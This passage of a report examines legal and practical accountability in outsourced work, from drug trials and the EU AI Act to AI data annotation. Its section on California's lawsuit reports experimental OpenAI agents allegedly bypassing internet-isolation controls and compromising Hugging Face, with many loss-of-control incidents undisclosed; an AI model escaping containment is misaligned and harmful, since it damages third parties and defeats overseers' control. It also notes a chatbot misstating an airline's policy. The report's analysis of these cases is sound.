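FDA rejected govorestat the same week it sent the letter. Applied's share price fell by about 90%, its chief executive left and it withdrew its European application, according to Fierce Biotech's *Applied Therapeutics CEO steps down in wake of FDA rejection, warning letter*. Investors sued. The warning letter doesn't give FDA's reasons for the rejection, so it is unclear how much the deleted data contributed.

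### Three causes, three remedies

Baxter couldn't see the firms at the top of its supply chain. Emergent and the organizations paying it saw the problem but didn't act on it. Applied didn't control the records of its own trial. These three causes need different remedies, so a company that misidentifies the cause will waste money on the wrong one.

When a company can't see a supplier, auditing the intermediary more often may not help much. Baxter could have visited Changzhou SPL every month and still seen contaminated lots pass the standard test. It needed the names of the workshops that supplied each lot, the right to visit them, and a test that could detect contaminants.

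Emergent's plant lacked someone with the power to stop production and no reason to fear using it. Another audit would only have added to the warnings it already had. A customer can provide some of this by contract. For example, it could require the plant to report every rejected batch and stop the line after three in a row, and pay only for usable doses. During a pandemic, the customer would also have to accept the resulting delay.

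Control of records is the easiest of the three to fix. Before a trial starts, the sponsor can arrange to receive its own copy of the data, including audit trails, and deny the vendor permission to delete anything. As soon as an inspector contacts it, the sponsor can also tell every vendor not to touch the files. Applied promised several of these measures only after the data was gone.

The causes can also occur together in one chain. Baxter didn't know about the rejected workshop, but Changzhou SPL did, and used its heparin anyway. Applied lost control of its electronic records. It also left the low doses out of its report even though it knew about them within months, and better backups would not have prevented that omission.

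## Who is answerable in law when AI work is outsourced?

The FDA could hold Applied Therapeutics to account for its vendor's deletions because drug law already made the sponsor responsible for the trial. AI law has no equivalent general rule. The European Union divides duties between the firm that supplies an AI system and the firm that uses it, and its new product liability law lets an injured person claim full compensation from any of the companies that are liable. In the United States and Canada, courts have mostly applied much older laws on discrimination and misleading statements to companies that let software make decisions.

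### How a customer becomes the provider

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on the provider, the party that develops an AI system or puts it on the market under its own name. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and running some medical devices. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties.

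A deployer can become a provider without writing any code. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies such a system, which roughly means making a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects whether the system complies. The third way is to give an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A recruitment agency that uses a general office chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, though it may know almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

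The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms of use could therefore leave the agency with all of a provider's duties and no right to the developer's documents, even if the agency never read that sentence.

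A firm that rebrands a system can agree with the original developer to divide the obligations differently, because the Act's rebranding rule is "without prejudice" to such contracts. The firm can evidently leave the paperwork with the developer, but it is less clear whether the contract would protect the firm from a regulator. A cautious firm would assume that it doesn't.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes used or integrated in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. "Services" arguably covers firms that label training data or test the model. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The requirement covers only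 direct suppliers, not their subcontractors.

### Competent people with authority

Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are suitable. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Large companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

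Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties to take care, not guarantees of a result. For example, a deployer must have a monitoring system but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will be harmed. They treat the duty to suspend a risky system as the exception, because it is absolute.

Under Article 26, the hypothetical hospital would be responsible for the night-shift operator's competence even though the staffing agency chose and briefed the operator. The operator must also have authority. A temporary worker who may clear notices but may not wake a radiologist lacks the means to do the job of oversight. Reed and colleagues warn that the Act's detailed process rules tend to turn compliance into box-ticking.

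Article 4 is broader because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Its 2024 wording, which began to apply in February 2025, requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate AI systems on their behalf. These other people include agency workers and contractors' employees, so the duty still applies when a company uses someone else's staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments and the Commission to encourage literacy, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A firm should check the amended article before relying on the original wording.

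The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. Duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The hospital's scan system is medical software, so the 2028 date would probably apply to it. Some older systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market only once its design changes significantly.

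Nobody can yet enforce Article 26 against a deployer that leaves an untrained temporary worker in charge, though data protection, medical device and employment law still apply. A company that signs a five-year outsourcing contract today would be wise to include the training and information duties in it, since it may have little bargaining power left by the time they take effect.

### Who pays the injured person?

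The revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) notes that a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it goes on the market.

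The manufacturer of the finished product is liable. The maker of a component, including software, is also liable if the component was defective, made the whole product defective, and became part of it under the manufacturer's control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

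These companies are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can recover the whole sum from any of them. Suppose a defective model causes a medical product to miss a bleed on the brain, and a court awards the patient €200,000. The patient can collect all of it from the company that sold the product, which can then try to recover some or all of it from the company that made the model. If the model's maker has gone bankrupt, the seller bears the loss instead of the patient. None of the companies can limit by contract what it owes the patient, so a cap like the one in the staffing agency's contract would not affect this claim.

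The directive also helps claimants who struggle to find evidence in a long chain. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

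But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not compensate a job applicant whom a biased program rejects. It also covers only products, not badly performed services. If the hospital's scan system gave a correct warning and the operator misread it, the software may not have been defective, and the patient would have to sue the hospital or the agency under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring claims based on fault in the use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

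The directive probably doesn't cover contractors that do human work for developers, for a similar reason. It doesn't treat information as a product, so a firm that mislabels training data is unlikely to count as the maker of a component. If the bad labels made a model defective, the developer would be liable to the injured person and could recover money from the labelling firm only through its contract.

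### Workday and the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through it and got none. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that American employment discrimination law didn't cover it because it wasn't the employer.

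In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that, on Mobley's account, the employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, because its software rejected some candidates and recommended others. She contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, which sorts names as its user directs. She rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

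The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would break the law. The court didn't find that Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone, and Workday denies that they did. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, again without finding discrimination.

The agent theory adds the vendor as a responsible party, while the employer remains liable for its own hiring. To show why the theory is needed, the judge gave the example of a vendor that deliberately builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers that use it. The employers would have no intention to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination.

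### Air Canada and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 to ask about flights after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the website gave the airline's real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay the difference.

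In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot and ordered it to pay the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another.

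Unlike the Workday ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a final decision on the facts, but it is a small claims decision and doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning would probably also apply if an outside firm had built the chatbot, since Moffatt dealt only with the airline. Air Canada would then have had to rely on its contract with the builder to recover the C$812.

### Can the company reconstruct what its AI did?

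On 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department issued a memorandum on how prosecutors should judge companies' controls over AI, which the federal government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". Prosecutors already consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. According to the department's announcement, the guidance applies to companies that "develop, deploy, or use" the technology, so it covers customers as well as developers (Department of Justice, 2026).

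*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations". The memorandum also leaves the elements of every offence unchanged. A company isn't criminally liable merely because an AI system behaved unexpectedly. Handing a task to AI doesn't protect the company or its staff from liability, however. Where an offence requires knowledge or intent, prosecutors still have to prove it, and evidence of weak controls usually won't be enough. Some offences require no intent, so a food company's president who left pest control to an AI system could still be convicted, as John Park was.

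Prosecutors should examine what the company allowed the AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risks of the delegated work. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" don't prove that a company's controls work. Regulators expect similar oversight from a drug sponsor, but the sponsor has to supervise from the first day of the trial, while federal prosecutors will ask about a company's supervision only once they suspect a crime.

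Prosecutors will ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the AI system did, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026). Robinson imagines an AI agent that changes the price in a supplier contract overnight, emails the other party and books the order. To reconstruct this, the company would need the agent's instructions, any warnings that staff received, the email and the booking. The model's developer or another software firm may hold some of these records.

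The memorandum specifically addresses zero data retention, under which the model's developer doesn't store a customer's inputs or the model's outputs. Companies often choose it for good reasons, such as keeping medical or legal information private. But if an agent misbehaves, the developer may have no records to give investigators. Prosecutors are to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A company could keep the information private and still preserve evidence by storing its own protected copy while the developer keeps none. Applied Therapeutics promised much the same remedy after its vendor deleted the children's data.

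Smalley also quotes a passage from the guidance under which detecting a problem, repairing it promptly and reporting it can "strongly support" a finding that the company's programme worked. This may counter a bad incentive that Reed and colleagues describe, in which a company that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself while a company that hardly looks can plead ignorance. The effect is modest, though, because the memorandum guides prosecutors' discretion and the department may revise it.

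### California's case against OpenAI

California is testing in court how far a developer is legally responsible for what its AI agents do to people who had no dealings with it. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised Hugging Face's systems.

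The attorney general's account of OpenAI's conduct is still an allegation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, the state claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly.

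An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at its first stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

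California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The first forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, with penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The second covers interference with rights the public shares, and doesn't require a contract between the company and the people affected. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. The defendants also include "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add parties it identifies later. Those could in principle include contractors, though the complaint's opening allegations concern OpenAI's own decisions.

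### One answerable party or several?

Most regulation holds the firm that uses an AI system responsible for what it does. Reed and colleagues argue that this can't work if that firm alone is liable, because it often lacks the necessary knowledge and control. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks appear only in use, when several firms' choices combine, even if each choice was reasonable.

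Reed and colleagues doubt that the user can get the missing information just by demanding it in the contract, because the user has to know what to ask for and the supplier has to understand why it matters. Suppliers are also likely to resist making promises about agents whose behaviour they can't predict. If the user can't get the information, punishing them does little to reduce the risk.

Reed and colleagues propose bringing suppliers within the regulator's reach as well, as British financial regulation already does in two ways. First, the Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource to ensure that a supplier discloses problems that could affect its work, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering standard terms for financial customers. Second, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its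 failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then complete yearly self-assessments and tests of how it would cope with a crisis. Reed and colleagues expect the large AI developers to become candidates for designation. Microsoft funded their research, though the proposal would probably increase regulation of Microsoft.

The case for making a single party answerable is that a company that chooses to use an AI system also chooses the risk. European data protection authorities have taken this view. Reed and colleagues describe an automated system at the Dutch tax authority that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system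 and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

Blycha and colleagues argue that harm from an AI agent can be legally foreseeable even when nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do. In negligence law, a defendant generally has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. After several published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, a company that deploys one should expect that kind of harm. California similarly calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, developers will find it harder to use an agent's independence as an excuse.

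A law could go further and make the deployer strictly liable for everything its agents do. Blycha and colleagues consider this an open question. They fear that companies would avoid using agents if they could not practically manage or insure the risk, and they propose a legal registry of agents as part of the solution. Because they are promoting their own design, they have an interest in making the problem look large. Employers have long insured themselves against their employees' mistakes, and insurers may well learn to cover the mistakes of AI agents too.

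Drug law shows that making a single party answerable can work if the law also gives that party access to what its contractors know. The international trial guideline gives the sponsor this access. Under the American trial rule, a contractor can also answer to FDA directly, somewhat as Workday may have to answer for employers' hiring. The AI Act has no general duty to audit suppliers or oversee subcontractors. Its written agreement under Article 25(4) resembles a quality agreement. But the Act expressly protects suppliers' trade secrets, whereas FDA doesn't let a drug contractor withhold validation results from the owner as trade secrets. Deployers get less information than providers, mainly the instructions for use.

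The dispute is easier to settle for compensation than for prevention. Joint liability lets the injured person pursue one company and leaves the suppliers to split the bill, so nobody has to choose between one answerable party and several. It works less well for a duty such as training the night shift, which one party needs to hold. The hospital is the obvious choice because it decides who may use the system. But it can't find out on its own that the vendor has changed what a warning means, so the law should require the vendor to tell it.

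## Who oversees the contract workers who label and rate data for AI?

The EU AI Act's rule on written agreements covers only a provider's direct suppliers, but many annotators, the people who label and rate data for AI, work for firms further down the supply chain. Their work includes outlining pedestrians in photographs, writing sample answers and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The AI company decides what to buy, but a contractor usually supervises the annotators. No general rule requires the AI company to find out how well the contractor supervises them.

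### From Google to a rater's laptop

Google buys ratings of its AI products from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some of the raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group. The two organisations surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, so the survey may have attracted the unhappiest workers, but it is unusually detailed about who does what.

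Google decides how raters should judge an answer. Until late 2024, for example, it encouraged raters who lacked expertise in a specialised subject to pass the answer to someone who had it. It then began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. The vendor typically turns such policies into detailed instructions, and the vendor or a staffing firm trains the raters. Other contractors check the results, often with software that flags anyone who misses a target for speed or accuracy.

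The vendor can then suspend the rater or end the job. In the survey, 31% of the workers had been suspended, and 88% of those received no pay while suspended. One worker lost three months of work on Outlier, a platform owned by the annotation company Scale AI, and suspected that an automatic flag was the only reason. A manager eventually got the account restored.

This division of work separates the people who notice faulty instructions from the people who can correct them. An AI fact-checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that they caused three quarters of all unusable work. Brookings, an American research institute, notes that subcontracted data workers often have no clear way to report unfair treatment. Raters probably have no better way to report a bad instruction.

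The accountability horizon also limits what annotators can see. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, the journalist Dias (2026) describes how vendors often advertise projects under nicknames without naming the client, and make workers sign non-disclosure agreements. A project called "Spoofy Doo" on the vendor Telus's platform paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage, and Dias couldn't find out who wanted them. Workers who don't know what the data are for can't warn anyone that the data are unsuitable.

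In poorer countries, annotators may have even less in writing. A report by the German development agency GIZ (2026) describes many workers in Africa and Asia with no written terms of employment. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found annotation outsourcing centres in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Kenya, one of the main hubs, has no law on annotation work, according to the news agency AFP (2025).

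### How a bad rating changes a model

Developers commonly use ratings to train a chatbot in two steps. They first train a separate program, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the predicted chance that a rater would choose the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first score minus the second. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores. A rater's mistake can therefore affect the scores of many similar answers that the rater never saw.

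Careless ratings do limited damage if the mistakes are random. Suppose 80 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, a gap of 1.39 in A's favour. If ten of the hundred stop reading and choose at random, about 77 people still choose A, and the gap shrinks to 1.21. Even if those ten always choose the answer they think is worse, about 74 people choose A and the gap is 1.05. In both cases, the chatbot is still trained to favour A, but less strongly.

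A mistake that most raters share is worse. Suppose answer B cites an invented court case. Looking it up would take ten minutes, but the raters have five. B is better written, so 70 of the 100 raters prefer it to A. The reward model scores B higher than A, and hiring another thousand raters on the same terms would only make the wrong result look more certain. The developers will then train the chatbot to write more answers like B.

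Time limits like this are common. Of the surveyed workers who had to meet an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article by the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, reports similar complaints from Outlier's European workers, who usually had about 20 minutes per task and lost half their pay if they took longer. The article draws on 35 interviews by DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work.

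Deadlines can also distort safety data. A former Outlier worker had two-hour slots to make an AI model misbehave, and earned nothing if it didn't. Somebody in that position has good reason to look for easy failures rather than a serious one that might take three hours to find. The developer would then learn more about easy failures than serious ones.

Annotators also produce the answer keys that developers use to test models. A wrong label in a test set makes a correct answer look wrong or a wrong answer look correct. If the same hurried workforce labels both the training and test data, the model may learn an error and then be marked correct for repeating it.

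### Why two raters can agree and both be wrong

Vendors can check annotations by mixing in hidden test questions whose answers they already know, and can suspend workers who get too many wrong. They can also give the same task to several people and take the majority answer, or calculate how often the workers agree.

Suppose two raters each accept or reject the same 100 chatbot answers about medicines. If one decision is much more common than the other, the percentage of answers they agree on is misleading, because they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this chance agreement.

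| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 80 | 5 |
| First rater rejects | 5 | 10 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers. But each of them accepts 85, and two people who accepted 85% of answers at random would agree on some of them anyway. Both would accept 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time and both would reject 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, which makes 74.5% in total. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could have been:

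kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means raters agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.6 is substantial agreement. Correcting for chance helps identify raters who don't read the answers. If an honest rater accepts 85 of 100 answers, a colleague who accepts all 100 without reading them would match that rater on 85 but have a kappa of 0.

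Now suppose the raters' instructions cover clarity and relevance but not doses, and 12 of the 80 answers that both raters accept recommend a dangerous dose. Kappa is still 0.61, because it measures how much the raters agree with each other, not whether they are right. Training them better on the same instructions might even raise kappa.

Cheating can raise kappa as well. If both raters secretly ask the same chatbot to judge the answers, they might both accept 84, both reject 14 and differ on only two. Kappa would then rise to 0.92, although neither rater had judged the answers. At Semler, the Indian laboratory, inspectors treated blood results that were too similar as a sign of fraud. A vendor that rewards its raters for agreeing has little reason to be suspicious of high scores.

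Hidden test questions don't solve this if the same people write the questions and the instructions. A rater who notices the dangerous dose would be marked wrong. Similarly, a non-expert marked down the answers of a former Outlier worker with expertise in business. Managers advised people in this position to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

An AI company can find shared errors by having specialists from outside the vendor repeat a random sample of the ratings, much as engineers repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat. The specialists should judge the answers before they read the vendor's instructions, or they may make the same mistakes as the raters. This costs more than calculating kappa because a pharmacist's time is expensive, but the company could limit the checks to subjects where a wrong answer could hurt somebody.

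### Raters who asked a chatbot

Some annotators already use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors improving OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which put the workforce on some projects at more than ten thousand. One contractor said that people were using AI "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

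The projects rely on contractors to catch other contractors who use AI to do their work. One document tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They also may not use any AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly. They should look at the overall pattern of a person's work for warning signs such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell a suspect which signs they noticed, because that would help the suspect hide them next time. This is sensible, but it also makes it hard for an honest worker with a repetitive style to answer the accusation.

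Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a firm that supplies specialists to AI companies. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes contractors from the project when it confirms misuse.

A contractor who has a chatbot do the work is, in effect, subcontracting it without permission. In the EU, a drug manufacturer's contractor would need the client's approval before subcontracting, and the reasons apply here too. OpenAI is paying for human judgement, and if it gets a chatbot's instead, it may train its model on the tendencies and mistakes of another model, or of an earlier version of the same one. Some OpenAI contractors also read real users' conversations, which can contain personal information. Pasting these into an outside chatbot gives the users' information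 to another company.

Removing the worker deals with only part of the problem. Mercor's statement doesn't cover what happens to the ratings that person has already submitted. When a drug factory discovers a skipped step, it has to work out which batches are affected. To withdraw the worker's ratings, the AI company would need records linking each rating to a worker, and would have to know which models it had trained on them.

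Poor working conditions probably explain much of the workers' use of AI. In research in 2023 and 2024, Dias found Brazilians fact-checking posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They earned about ten cents a post and had to check 40 posts an hour, on subjects as complicated as politics and catastrophic floods. Under this pressure, and without adequate guidelines, workers often turned to ChatGPT. A ban on AI is hard to enforce when workers can't finish the job in the time allowed without it. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions about the work.

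Workers have used language models to do their tasks for nearly as long as ChatGPT has existed. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program that recognised machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and tested a writing task, so it gives no reliable figure for raters today, but it suggests that AI companies have had more than three years' warning of the practice.

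Workers can also spoil the data without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about sabotaging the training by choosing either random answers or the worst ones. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Judging by the earlier arithmetic, the contractor was probably right, as long as few others do the same.

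### Watching the worker

Vendors struggle to know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts on AI training platforms, including Outlier, so the person who passed the entry test may not be the person using the account. This is another kind of unapproved subcontracting, and an identity check is a reasonable response.

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under EU data protection law over its checks on Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses Scale of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers to undergo invasive biometric checks. It puts the number of Outlier freelancers at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI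 and Google among the customers.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), one complaint alleges that a tracking tool logged a worker's cursor movements and keyboard input. Others concern repeated identity checks and Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data. Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

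On some projects, a separate tool takes a screenshot of the worker's screen about once a minute. The worker has to switch it on, but can't do paid work on those projects without it. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, points out that Scale's own notice on this tool uses "legitimate interests" as its legal ground instead of the worker's consent. That ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. According to the notice, automatic detection can also lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single screenshot.

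Screen monitoring might catch a rater pasting tasks into a chatbot on the same computer, but not one using a chatbot on a phone. It reveals much less about the quality of the ratings, because a careless rater who clicks steadily can look more productive than a careful one who stops to think. Complete records similarly misled the drug companies' auditors.

### What clients could demand

AI companies often treat annotators' working conditions as the vendor's business. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), a study by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational companies, disputes that view. SOMO identified at least 30 vendors and platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The study relied on public sources, so its evidence about these companies' power comes mostly from revenues and events, not contract wording.

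A single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, while the client usually has several vendors to choose from. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which had been getting about 30% of its revenue from Google. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and its staff by at least 100. A year earlier, raters on the project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to work more efficiently, and SOMO doesn't prove that the raise was the reason. But other vendors could easily conclude that spending more on raters is risky.

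Clients can also own part of a vendor. In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google then cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's plans, and a month later Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that Meta's investment is not linked to the earnings or opportunities of people on Scale's platform.

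Amazon already vets some annotation vendors before recommending them to its cloud customers. Its promotional material mentions cybersecurity, technical controls and whether the vendor's employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but SOMO found no sign that Amazon also checks working conditions. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers, and Appen said that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025. Google has guidelines for buying data work ethically, and Microsoft found risks of low wages and unpaid labour when it reviewed its own AI supply chain. SOMO complains that outsiders can't tell whether such policies change anything.

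AI companies can set conditions for their vendors when they care about the result. A company that can require every rater to sign a non-disclosure agreement could also require a record of each rater's training. The conditions should also cover pay and deadlines, which affect the accuracy of the data as well as the welfare of the workers.

Vendors can fail to meet even the conditions that clients do care about. In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a cyberattack through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to AI models, and said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to Wired. A vendor like Mercor holds its workers' personal details and the confidential instructions of several competing clients, so one weak component can expose all of them. Mercor's clients had presumably never assessed LiteLLM, much as Baxter had never assessed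 the workshops that supplied its heparin.

Courts in Kenya are considering whether workers can hold the client responsible. The cases concern content moderators, who removed violent and abusive posts from Facebook, but the contracting chain is much the same as in data labeling. Meta hired Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, which employed the moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued both companies, and about 185 others later brought a second case. They accuse Meta and its partners of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting, among other things, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The second group wants $1.6 billion in compensation, AP reported in 2024.

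Meta has argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction because it isn't registered in the country, and that it wasn't responsible for the conditions of workers whom an intermediary had hired. The labour court rejected the jurisdiction argument in February 2023, and the court of appeal upheld that decision in September 2024, according to BHRRC, an organisation that tracks human rights claims against companies. Meta and the larger group had agreed in 2023 to try mediation. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its next rulings in both cases.

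The moderators have established that they can sue Meta in Kenya, but not that Meta owed them anything. Motaung's petition also asks for an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office. A drug company would be expected to audit a contractor's plant without a lawsuit, though its auditors would check for contaminated tablets rather than whether staff were exhausted.

### What a tablet packer has to know

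American drug law sets a training standard for everyone on a packing line, but no comparable rule covers annotators. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they label their data, but it sets no training standard for the people who do the labeling. Its original duty on AI literacy covers people who operate AI systems, but probably not those who help build them.

In the American survey, 46% of workers said they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for at least several times a week, and only 13% said this never happened. Just 15% called their training highly effective. More than a quarter weren't paid for training time, and one rater said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay. These are the workers' own opinions, and nobody tested whether they could do the tasks. But if workers at a drug factory gave the same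 answers, an inspector would want an explanation and would want to see what each worker had learned and when.

Some annotation, such as labeling photographs of cats, doesn't need a drug factory's precautions, because workers can learn on the job and a few mistakes won't hurt anyone. Under the clinical trial guideline, training also depends on what people already know. A doctor who rates medical answers for Mercor doesn't need medical training, but does need to know whether to reject an answer that is mostly right but has one wrong dose. A general rater without medical training needs to know when to leave that answer to the doctor.

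Workers also need to be able to leave a task to the doctor without losing pay. More than 60% of the workers with time limits at least occasionally skipped a task or referred it to someone else because they had too little time. If skipping means waiting unpaid for the next task, many will guess instead. Google's 2024 policy change makes guessing more likely because it encourages raters to judge the parts of a specialised answer that they understand, which is like asking them to approve the whole answer after checking only part of it.

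## What went wrong when AI companies outsourced safety testing?

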